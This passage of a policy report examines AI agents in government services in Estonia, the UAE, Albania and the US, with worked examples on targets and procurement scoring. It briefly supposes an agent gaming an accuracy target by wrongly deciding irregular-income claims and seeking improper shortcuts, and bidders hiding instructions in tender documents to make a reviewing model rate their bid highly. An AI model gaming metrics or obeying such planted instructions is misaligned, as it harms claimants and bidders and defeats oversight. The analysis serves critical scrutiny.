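The construction target sets a number for speed, 90% of permits in ten days, but none for how rigorously the agent must enforce the zoning and climate standards. If a better flood check would take another week, somebody has to decide whether it justifies the delay. Ilves and colleagues describe such choices as political ones that leaders have to make. They want leaders to define public value clearly enough for an agent to act on it, and to recognise when automation has failed. This would be difficult for a parliament, because legislators often write vague laws when they cannot agree on how much weight to give competing goals, and an agent would need those weights before it could start.

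Targets can also push aside whatever nobody measures. Take the benefit agent that must exceed 97% accuracy, and suppose that 95% of claims come from people with steady wages and 5% from people with irregular ones. If the agent gets 99.5% of the steady claims right and only half of the irregular ones, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.970

or just over 97%. The agent meets its target while it wrongly decides every second claim from the people whom Robodebt harmed most. The permit target has a similar weakness, because an agent could satisfy it by leaving the hardest tenth of the applications untouched indefinitely.

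This can happen without agents, as when Robodebt's staff left a telephone number off the letters to protect savings that were easy to count. An agent trying to improve its score could find many more such shortcuts than a team of officials, and might not recognise them as improper.

The Agentic State proposes publishing more measures. Fairness and error rates would appear next to speed, and leaders would correct the targets as they learned. This would reveal the benefit agent's errors if the office breaks them down by type of income. But someone would have to think of that group beforehand, and publishing a poor error rate does not oblige anyone to act on it. Human Services, for example, knew in 2014 that its averaged debts hardly ever matched the proper calculation.

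A harder objection is that a decision's legal validity often depends on following the required steps. If a municipality must consult the neighbours before it grants a building permit, a permit without consultation is unlawful even when the building is excellent and the neighbours would have agreed. The same is true of the duties to hear an applicant and to give reasons. Such duties protect people whose interests are not covered by any target. The white paper describes the future state as "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic; real-time, not predictable", but a claimant who suspects that her neighbour got better treatment will want consistency, and a café owner signing a five-year lease needs rules she can predict. *Administrative Democracy* (2022), a commentary on Susan Rose-Ackerman's work on executive rulemaking, doubts that outcomes and process can be cleanly separated.

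Ilves and colleagues leave some of this unresolved. They ask when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act, point out that interns already draft documents that a responsible official signs, and raise a power of attorney for agents as a possibility. They also question human review, asking whether it sometimes adds cost without value, and whether a citizen who insists on a human should accept a longer wait or a charge. A charge would fall mostly on people with unusual cases, since they have the best reason to distrust the automated answer.

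The legal objection has a fairly good answer for permits and benefits, although the white paper does not quite spell it out. A government can give the agent both an outcome to reach and a list of steps it may not skip. When handling a permit, for example, the agent could choose the order in which it checks documents but would still have to consult the neighbours. This gives up some speed but keeps most of the advantage over a rigid workflow.

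The same compromise does not work for rulemaking, where the steps that would disappear are the debate and the vote. Parties often fight over the thresholds themselves. If an agent lowered the income limit for housing benefit to meet a spending goal, the cleaner with two part-time jobs could lose her entitlement without a vote in parliament. Ilves and colleagues reply that such a system need not be less democratic, because it could learn from citizens' appeals, the time it takes to resolve a case, and even the emotions that software detects in their messages. But the people who appeal are not a representative sample of those affected. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots never replied, and an agent that learned from complaints might have treated their silence as satisfaction.

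The white paper suggests that executive agencies, which already make detailed rules below the level of legislation, could go first. It raises the question of whether public dashboards, citizens' juries or parliamentary committees could legitimise continuous changes. It does not explain why agents should succeed where earlier attempts to write law as code struggled. Faster service may lead people to accept agents while this is being tested. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) predicts that efficiency gains will win early acceptance and that concerns such as control will shape attitudes later, but few people have yet dealt with such services directly.

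### What Estonia has built

Estonia's digital government today is mainly the infrastructure that made the country well known. Estonians identify themselves and sign documents with an electronic identity, agencies exchange data through a system called X-tee, and a tool called Pääsuke manages who may represent whom. All of this is ordinary software rather than AI agents. The statement that "Estonia is not theorising about the agentic state – it is building one," from the programme of the Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*, is therefore generous.

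In 2020, the Estonian government presented Bürokratt, a planned AI assistant for the whole state. The name plays on the kratt, a creature in Estonian folklore that does its master's chores. People were to use the assistant to reach any public service by voice or text, much as the white paper later described. Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, promoted Bürokratt and also contributed to the white paper. Agencies put only part of this plan into service, in the form of website chatbots that answer questions and can pass the conversation to an official. Such a chatbot would tell the café owner which licence she needs, but she would still have to apply for it herself.

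The vision paper cites one other running system, according to ComplexDiscovery. This is the e-Justice portal, where software classifies and routes court documents. The article says this has significantly streamlined the work but gives no figure. Defense One (2025) reported that Estonia wants citizens to deal with the state primarily through AI, at least for many essential exchanges. Most of what has followed is preparation for that.

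The most concrete project is Reason Reserve, or Aruait in Estonian. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the project prepares public services to deal with agents that act for people and companies. It has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The authority held a launch event in June and plans to test one complete service process, but as of late October it had not announced a date for consulting suppliers.

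Its design separates permission to read data, to file documents and to sign them. A café owner might let her agent read her company's data but not file anything, or let it file a licence application that she still has to sign herself. She can withdraw a permission later, and the office must be able to establish what the agent did and on whose authority. The test should determine which steps the agent may take alone and which require a person to approve or sign.

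A companion project concerns the owners of AI agents. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to give agents official digital identities, also called "AI ID codes" in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An identity could let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments up to a fixed sum. The government has yet to develop the system. The proposal is part of Eesti.ai, a national programme that aims to double the value of Estonian labour by 2035. In June, most of the Eesti.ai projects that the government had approved in April were still at the analysis and tender stage. The most advanced was a training scheme, whose pilot had reached about 1,200 people in 35 workshops.

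Language may also slow progress. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which tests AI models, told the programme's advisers that their quality in Estonian is inconsistent and that simpler, cheaper models often do worse. An agency that chooses a cheaper model to save money could get an agent that misreads citizens' letters.

None of these projects lets an agent make an authority's decision or change a rule. Estonia is working on one part of the service-delivery layer and has started with the procedural matters of mandates, signatures and records. This is consistent with Ilves's safeguards, which always included a legal link between each agent and someone responsible. Still, Estonia is the country closest to the blueprint, and it has so far spent its effort on specifying which steps an agent may take.

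If that effort succeeds, government offices may face a surge in applications, because people who can apply for a licence with one sentence may apply for five. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, warn that measures against such surges can make access less equal. A fee for each application would reduce the number that agents submit, but it would also deter applicants who are short of money.

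## The United Arab Emirates' plan for half of government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) started with a target and a deadline, unlike Estonia, which started with mandates and signatures. On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government would move to agentic AI within two years. By late November the programme had a strategy, a shared technical platform and an assistant, which ministers had demonstrated on stage but the public cannot use until March 2027.

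### From the announcement to the strategy

The plan covers federal ministries and agencies, but not the governments of the seven emirates. WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes a phased rollout, with assessments of performance and impact preceding wider use. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the committee that runs it. For the two years, the government would judge ministers and heads of agencies on their ability to adopt agentic AI and their speed in doing so.

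In May the Cabinet told every federal body to form a team under its own minister or head. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), these teams carry out the change and set the targets and indicators for evaluating it. A minister who is assessed on speed therefore helps choose how it is measured. The first phase covers services for citizens, residents and businesses, and general public services.

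In September Sheikh Mohammed presented the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants to advise ministers by analysing policies and legislation and recommending a course of action (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026).

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a platform called FedAI. Federal bodies will use FedAI through a single gateway to develop, run and share agents. On 27 November the government named the first 17 companies to join the platform.

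The assistant, Mira, is the part of the plan that the public will see. At the launch on 23 November, an official demonstrated how a father planning a trip could ask Mira to check his family's passports. Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026) reports that, in the demonstration, Mira found that one child's passport had expired and filed the renewal, renewed the father's identity card, and issued a residency visa for the family's driver. Officials want every government service on Mira before the end of 2027. Estonia made a similar promise with Bürokratt in 2020 but got website chatbots, so a staged demonstration is weak evidence of what will work in March.

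### What the targets would measure

WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees. In May, Al Gergawi put the whole federal workforce at 80,000, so the target covers everyone. Course completions are easy to count, but they do not show whether an official can tell when an agent has misread a file. Al Gergawi also wanted the trained staff to have the productive capacity of 800,000 people, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Checking that would require a measure of output that applies to both a passport office and a finance ministry.

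The government also wants to cut the time for its operations by at least 50%. Whether it succeeds may depend on the choice of average. Suppose an office handles 90 renewals that take two days each and ten disputed cases that take 40 days each. The mean is

(90 × 2 + 10 × 40) ÷ 100 = 5.8 days

If an agent cuts the time for renewals to half a day and doesn't handle disputes, the mean falls by 23%, to 4.45 days. The median, the time for a typical case, falls by 75%. The office misses the target if it uses the mean but easily meets it if it uses the median, even though people with disputed cases wait as long as before.

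The plan's target is for at least 90% of agentic systems to run inside secure government infrastructure. Where the software runs matters for keeping personal data out of other hands, but the target would not measure who built the model or whether its decisions are correct. Because the target counts systems rather than cases, one large system outside that infrastructure could also handle more cases than nine small ones inside it.

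The last target, a 90% improvement in the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs, makes little sense if it refers to the share of correct decisions. An office that is already right more than about 53% of the time cannot become 90% more accurate, because its accuracy would exceed 100%. Perhaps the Cabinet means 90% fewer errors, which would reduce an office's wrong decisions from 5% to 0.5%. But in May the target for decisions was a 100% improvement, which would then mean no errors at all.

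### When agents run a service

The 50% figure is hard to interpret without a definition of a service. The federal government has 1,633 digital services and completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National's September report. That averages almost 190,000 transactions per service, though the popular ones presumably have far more. The government could convert the least-used half, about 817 services, and affect hardly anybody, or convert a few dozen popular ones and reach most users.

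Somebody also has to decide how much of the work an agent must do for a service to count as run by agents. In the demonstration's passport renewal, Mira finds the service, fills in the application from government data and submits it. Either an official or an agent could then examine the file and issue the passport. Both versions could count, but only the second hands over the decision. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, said that 50% is achievable "if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services". He thought that questions of trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

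Official wording has moved towards the easier definition. In April the target was agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", but in November it was "models supported by Agentic AI". The Cabinet has instructed all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira. On a generous reading, the government could therefore report nearly 100% by the end of 2027 without changing how anyone decides an application.

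The deadline is also a little imprecise. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, spoke in October of delivering half of federal services through AI agents within "the coming two years", according to *Omar Al Olama*, an Arabic newspaper report (Khalil, 2026). Counted from his speech, that period ends in October 2028, six months later than if it is counted from April 2026.

### From "decides" to "enables"

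In his English post in April, Sheikh Mohammed went further than the target, writing that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*). His Arabic post was milder, describing AI as an executive partner that would support decisions. By August, officials at a workshop on the programme were working under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

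The Arabic name for the technology also softened. The April post, reprinted in Emarat Al Youm's *Mohammed bin Rashid Announces a New Government System for the Shift to AI* (2026), called it self-executing and self-directing AI. In November officials called it "assistant AI", the term used in WAM's Arabic report *UAE Government Announces First Group of Partners* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether the plan changed or only its description. Someone who sets a goal for an agent and never looks at a file could still be said to lead. The workshop also discussed a way of classifying tasks. If that classification specifies which tasks an agent may complete alone, an outsider would learn much more from it than from the slogan.

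Under Mira's official guide, users keep some control. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) reports that Mira will not make a payment without the user's approval, and that "the decision and approval remain with the user". The decision here is whether to apply. A man can therefore avoid renewing a visa he no longer wants, but if he applies and is refused, he still won't know whether a person or an agent refused him.

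### Abu Dhabi's separate programme

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, wants to automate all its government processes and has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (US$3.5 billion) for its 2025–2027 digital strategy, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026). In November 2026 the emirate announced that it was working with OpenAI to convert some of its laws and policies into a form that AI systems can process.

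When somebody applies for a permit, the system checks the application against these rules and links the result to the clause it is based on. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* reports that routine cases can run autonomously, while officials review complex ones and remain responsible for final decisions. The government does not intend the system to decide alone in high-stakes cases or those that materially affect someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This limit is sensible, but business licences are among the next services planned, and a café owner may not open without one.

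The link to a clause would be a valuable part of a decision record but not enough by itself, because it identifies the rule but not how the system established the facts. For example, Robodebt's debt notices could have cited the correct income test and still relied on averaged wages.

The only pilot so far checks food imports. Faisal Al Hawi, an official at the department in charge, told The National that some complex cases now take minutes instead of a few days to a week (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). He added that the AI does the preliminary checks and people still make the decisions.

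### Dependence on suppliers

Both programmes depend on outside companies. FedAI's first 17 partners include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Cohere, alongside Emirati companies such as the technology group G42, according to WAM's list. Abu Dhabi's system runs OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

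Officials describe FedAI as sovereign. Hosting a model inside the country keeps the data there, but the supplier may still control the model's updates, price and terms of use. If an update makes an agent read employers' filings differently, residence permit applications could start failing even though the law has not changed. FedAI reduces this risk by allowing several suppliers and letting the government host open models itself. An office with its own copy of a model can keep using a version it has tested, but switching a working service to another model would still take time and new testing.

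The government also depends, less obviously, on outside companies for expertise. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) names nine companies that will help train federal employees in agentic AI, and seven of them are also FedAI partners. These companies know their products well, but officials also need to learn when not to buy an agent, and a company that sells agents has little reason to teach that.

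### The objections and the case for speed

Before the end of April, Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless. They point out that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, but an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. Because an agent builds each step on the last, they add, the cause is effectively untraceable by the time the harm becomes visible. They also argue that such systems reverse the burden of proof, making citizens prove their innocence.

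Their account of the Dutch childcare benefits affair blames the algorithm too much, and none of their examples involved AI agents. The argument about scale still holds, since Robodebt used only simple arithmetic and reached hundreds of thousands of people. A phased rollout would limit the damage if somebody stops it when errors appear. The way the government assesses its ministers discourages this, because a minister who pauses a faulty agent falls behind on speed of adoption, which Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call "a vendor's metric".

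The lost causal trail is more of a design problem than an inevitable result. An office can keep full decision records, although that costs money and somebody has to be able to interpret them. Mira could lighten the burden of proof for most people because it uses documents the government already holds, but problems arise when those documents are wrong. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because the system cannot parse his employer's filings. He would have to find and correct an error in papers he did not write.

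The government argues that people spend too much time on paperwork. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026) quotes the prime minister's message to officials that "the true measure of success lies in people's satisfaction and quality of life". Help in people's own languages may be the strongest part of this argument, since most residents are foreigners. One demonstration showed Mira guiding a worker in Tagalog, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). Someone who now pays a human agent to fill in an Arabic form would gain a lot from that.

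There appears to be no independent evaluation of the federal programme or Abu Dhabi's pilot yet. The available results come from the officials responsible for both projects. The industry ministry, for instance, reports that AI saves it about 14,600 staff hours a year. At 1,800 working hours per person, that equals about eight full-time employees, which is useful but far from a tenfold increase in the federal workforce's capacity.

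### Legitimacy without elections

Voters do not choose the UAE's government. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates select the president. The Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and a limited electorate chooses half of its members. The government therefore has little input legitimacy and has to rely largely on output legitimacy, which is consistent with its emphasis on satisfaction.

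The prime minister can question ministers about the programme and judge their performance, which comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability. But people whose applications fail have no part in this relationship. They need a way to get reasons for the decision and have it reviewed, which a government can provide without holding elections. The UAE could therefore offer considerable throughput legitimacy if it chose to.

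The case may eventually show whether people are content to let agents handle their affairs if the service is fast and convenient. It cannot show whether voters elsewhere would accept the same arrangement, since they are used to being able to remove a government. High satisfaction would also be hard to interpret. The government already reported 92% satisfaction with its priority services before Mira, and a foreign worker whose right to stay depends on a permit may not want to complain about the office that issues it. Figures on refusals, appeals and reversed decisions, broken down by nationality and type of permit, would be better evidence of how the programme treats people it decides against.

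## Albania's virtual minister for public procurement

Albanian voters can remove their government, and its ministers answer to parliament. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included a piece of software, Diella, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. He promised that it would end corruption in public tenders, in which companies compete for public contracts. Diella has so far had little to do with tenders.

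### What Diella does

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", runs on OpenAI's language models, which the government uses through Microsoft's cloud. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's digital infrastructure, wrote the workflows that guide Diella's responses. AKSHI launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where people apply for certificates and other public services. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress.

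At first Diella mainly told people which service they needed. By September 2025 it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government page reprinted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The portal's existing software still produced the documents, so the seal makes Diella's role look larger than it was.

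Version 4.0, which Rama presented on 31 October 2026, does more for the user than earlier versions. United Daily News' *Albania's AI Assistant Upgraded*, a Taiwanese report based on Albania's state news agency, describes how a pensioner can ask for a pension certificate by voice. Diella identifies the service, opens the form, asks whether the certificate is for use in Albania or abroad, fills in the information the state already holds, and asks for anything missing. The voice commands cover 19 services, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. For these services, Diella is a modest AI agent and goes further than the website chatbots that came out of Estonia's Bürokratt. Issuing a pension certificate requires no judgment because it confirms a fact already on file.

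24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in mid-November the government put the total at more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents, or about 19 interactions per document. This ratio is hard to interpret because an interaction could be a whole application or a single question, and neither figure measures how often people got what they came for.

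### The promised work on tenders

Diella has very probably not evaluated a tender yet. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described tender evaluation as a future step and noted that the government had not fully explained how it would work. On 17 November, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which one purchasing body would serve many state institutions. He said that work to set up the system was beginning, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

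Under this model, AI would analyse risks and prepare tender documents. Companies would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella would manage a virtual file on every business. This could make it harder to exclude an unwanted bidder over a missing certificate, which is a common pretext. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. Neither announcement makes clear whether Diella or Gjoni would score bids or help an official score them.

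### The decree, the speech and the vote

President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees, one on 12 September 2025 appointing Rama as prime minister and one on 15 September appointing the cabinet. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister for AI. Neither gave the virtual minister, Diella, any powers of its own, but the government's website lists it as a minister.

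On 18 September Rama played parliament a video of the avatar. He gave it the floor during his own speech, arguing that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker stopped the session after 25 minutes. The government's programme then passed without the usual debate, with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Opposition members did not vote. They complained about the missing debate, although their own protest had helped prevent it. Parliament approved the cabinet without questioning Rama about what the software would do or who would correct it.

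El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* quotes two statements by Rama. He said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, and that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". The first statement is more plausible, and it undermines the second. If an official still makes the final decision, a company can still bribe that official. The software could at best make a corrupt decision easier to detect. To rule out bribery at that stage, the government would have to stop officials from departing from the software's result, which would in practice give the software the final decision.

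Rama has not settled on either full automation or human checking. In November 2026 he said he was aiming for procurement entirely through AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026). Later that month he promised that people would be able to check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to what he had first suggested. The two aims are compatible if the software does the routine work and keeps a full record of its decisions, but he has not described such a record.

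### The investigation of AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

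These allegations had not been proven in court as of mid-August 2026. Prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews, which relies on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The investigation was still open, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the software.

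AKSHI, the agency that would control the software, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Austrian magazine Kosmo, and Diella is supposed to help police purchases by the ministries he leads. Denisa Kele, an IT lecturer in Tirana quoted by Kosmo, warns that Diella could become a well-disguised tool for abuse if the people who programmed it are corrupt. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, raises a similar concern in El País, that AI could centralise power instead of exposing its misuse.

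Rama answered calls for his resignation by saying that AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and over 7,000 years of queuing. Even if these figures are right, they don't address the accusation, because an agency can run a convenient portal and still rig the contracts behind it.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The opposition Democratic Party took the decrees to the Constitutional Court. Its 39 deputies argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and had given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also argued that only a real person can hold government office, because an algorithm cannot account to citizens for what it does. The court heard the case in May 2026, rejected the request on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

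The majority considered three ways in which it might review the decrees, and found all of them closed, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains:

- **Review of general rules.** The court can strike down legal rules that conflict with the constitution. The contested clauses applied to one named person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule.
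- **Disputes over powers.** A fifth of the members of parliament can bring some cases, but these deputies had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.
- **Eligibility for office.** The court can examine whether someone may hold a constitutional office. Diella holds none, since it is a software platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently.

The court therefore did not decide whether a government may call software a minister. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* rightly stresses that the decision did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. The decrees remained in force because the majority read them as appointing only people.

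The judges still used the case to set out principles. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, responsibilities or accountability. The body or official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse. The court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight, data protection, safeguards against discrimination, and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data.

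These conditions are more useful to a company that loses a tender than the result of the case. If Diella's score leads an official to reject a bid, the official cannot answer that the software decided. But the court did not examine whether Diella meets the conditions or order the government to change anything. Their practical effect will become clearer only when somebody challenges an actual decision.

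Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). Their objection has some force, because the majority's reading lets the government tell voters that it has an incorruptible minister while its legal position depends on Diella not being a minister. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the first ground was enough. He warned that by ruling on questions the deputies had not raised, the court might prevent others from raising them later.

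### Where corruption can enter an automated tender

In one speech to parliament, Diella's avatar delivered a scripted line that it has no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. The same is true of any computer program, but many people handle a tender before and after the scoring, and at each stage somebody can favour a company without changing the calculation.

When a hospital wants to buy a scanner, for example, it first writes a specification describing what it needs. A corrupt official can require dimensions that only one manufacturer offers, and the software will correctly exclude all the others. AI that prepares the documents could spread the problem if it uses an earlier, rigged tender as its template.

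The hospital then chooses the criteria for comparing the bids. The criterion "experience with this hospital's systems" may give points only to the current supplier, even though it sounds reasonable.

Next come the weights, which determine how much each criterion counts. Suppose company A offers a scanner for €1 million with a quality score of 70, and company B, which has a friend in the hospital, offers one for €1.2 million with a quality score of 90. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and B gets 100 × 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83.3. If price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, the totals are

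A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88

B: 0.6 × 83.3 + 0.4 × 90 ≈ 86

and A wins. If each counts for half, they become

A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85

B: 0.5 × 83.3 + 0.5 × 90 ≈ 86.7

and B wins, for €200,000 more. B comes out ahead whenever price counts for less than about 55%. Both sets of weights are defensible, and the arithmetic is right in both cases. An official who knows roughly what the friend will offer can choose the weights accordingly, and an auditor who checks only the scoring will find nothing wrong.

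The data can also be false. Under Albania's plan, information about each company would come from its virtual file. This would save work, but a clerk who enters a nonexistent tax debt could exclude the company from every tender until somebody corrects the file. Bidders can also supply misleading data. They might agree on who will win, with the others submitting overpriced bids to make the winner's look cheap. If a language model reads the bids, a company might hide instructions in its documents telling the model to rate its bid highly.

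The last point of entry is control of the system. Whoever administers it may be able to see rival offers before the deadline, change the instructions, or switch to another model. Since agents can give different results on identical tasks, as the ShellBench tests showed, an administrator could also run the evaluation several times and keep the result that favours a friend. A decision record would expose this only if it included every run and the administrator could not edit it. The alleged scheme at AKSHI is a warning because the people under suspicion ran the agency that would administer the system.

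### What automated checks can do

Automation can still help fight corruption, especially when software flags warning signs and people award the contracts. Auditors can read only a sample of tenders, but software can check all of them for rival bids with the same telephone number, bidders whose owners work for the buyer, or deadlines so short that only a company with advance notice could meet them. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to scan tender notices and alert its auditors to suspicious ones.

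Such alerts are often wrong, even when the software is good. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and the software flags 80% of the rigged ones and 10% of the clean ones. It flags 400 rigged and 950 clean tenders, so the share of alerts that are correct is

400 ÷ (400 + 950) ≈ 30%

An auditor who picked tenders at random would find a rigged one 5% of the time, so one who checks the tenders flagged by the software finds rigged ones about six times as often. But about 70% of the flagged tenders are clean, so an office that automatically cancelled every flagged tender would punish mostly honest buyers and bidders.

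The evidence for putting tenders online is better than the evidence for letting AI judge them. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande, 2016) examined public works in India and Indonesia as regions there adopted electronic procurement. It found no fall in prices, but road quality improved in India, delays became shorter in Indonesia, and winning companies more often came from outside the region. Ordinary software had made it easier for outsiders to learn about a tender and submit a bid, which suggests that some of the benefit Albania hopes for does not depend on AI.

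Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to assess Diella properly. The government could make a later assessment much easier by publishing each tender's criteria and weights before bids arrive, and by letting one body change the system and a separate one inspect its records. The manual checks Rama promised would also help, because a losing company could look for any mistake itself. The company would then need to be able to appeal safely, which one entrepreneur who appealed against AKSHI's tenders could not do if the prosecutors are right about the kidnapping.

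## AI in the writing and repeal of United States federal rules

Albania's government has yet to describe the record its procurement software will keep, but American agencies have had to explain their rules in public since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court can strike down a rule if the explanation is poor. Some agencies now use AI to pick rules for repeal, draft new ones, or sort public comments.

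### How an agency makes a rule

Congress often sets a goal by statute and leaves the details to an agency. Suppose a safety agency has capped the length of freight trains and now wants to raise the cap. Under the usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes the proposed change and explains it. Anyone may then send written comments. The agency considers them, answers the significant objections, and publishes a final rule with a preamble that gives its legal and policy reasons. People harmed by the rule can generally sue. The court then examines the record, meaning the evidence, comments and reasons the agency had before it when it decided.

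Publishing the proposal alerts people who live beside the track while the agency can still change it, which adds to throughput legitimacy. The comments provide some input legitimacy, and they can also improve the rule, because a train driver may know something the agency doesn't. One engineer's sound calculation can count for more than thousands of identical letters, because comments are not votes. The agency has to answer objections, so it can't quietly ignore the engineer. Court review makes the agency accountable in Bovens's sense, because an outside forum can question its reasons and cancel the rule.

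Judges ask whether the statute allows the rule and whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. They consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) describes this review as deferential in theory but often rigorous in practice, extending even to single errors of fact or logic.

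The procedure is slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change one number, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one, but the Trump administration has sometimes skipped them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes an executive order that loosened water-flow limits on showerheads and declared a comment period unnecessary, a shortcut that did not require AI.

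### DOGE's tool for choosing rules to repeal

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led until May. The presentation described an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find about 100,000 that the law no longer required. Agencies were to finish their own lists by 1 September, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Public Citizen's *WaPo*, which excerpts the newspaper's report, states that the goal was to eliminate half of all rules by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, in January 2026.

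The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was the test case. An employee there told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including misreadings of the text that led to false claims that a rule went beyond its statute. According to The Daily Beast, HUD replied that it intended the tool to add to its staff's judgment, not replace it.

Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later obtained records about SweetREX, an AI tool that DOGE pitched to HUD and named after one of its associates, Christopher Sweet. It may or may not be the same tool. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would decide. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the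 tool's targets included rules that imposed costs on private companies. Nearly every safety rule does that, so the criterion is little help in judging whether a rule is worth keeping.

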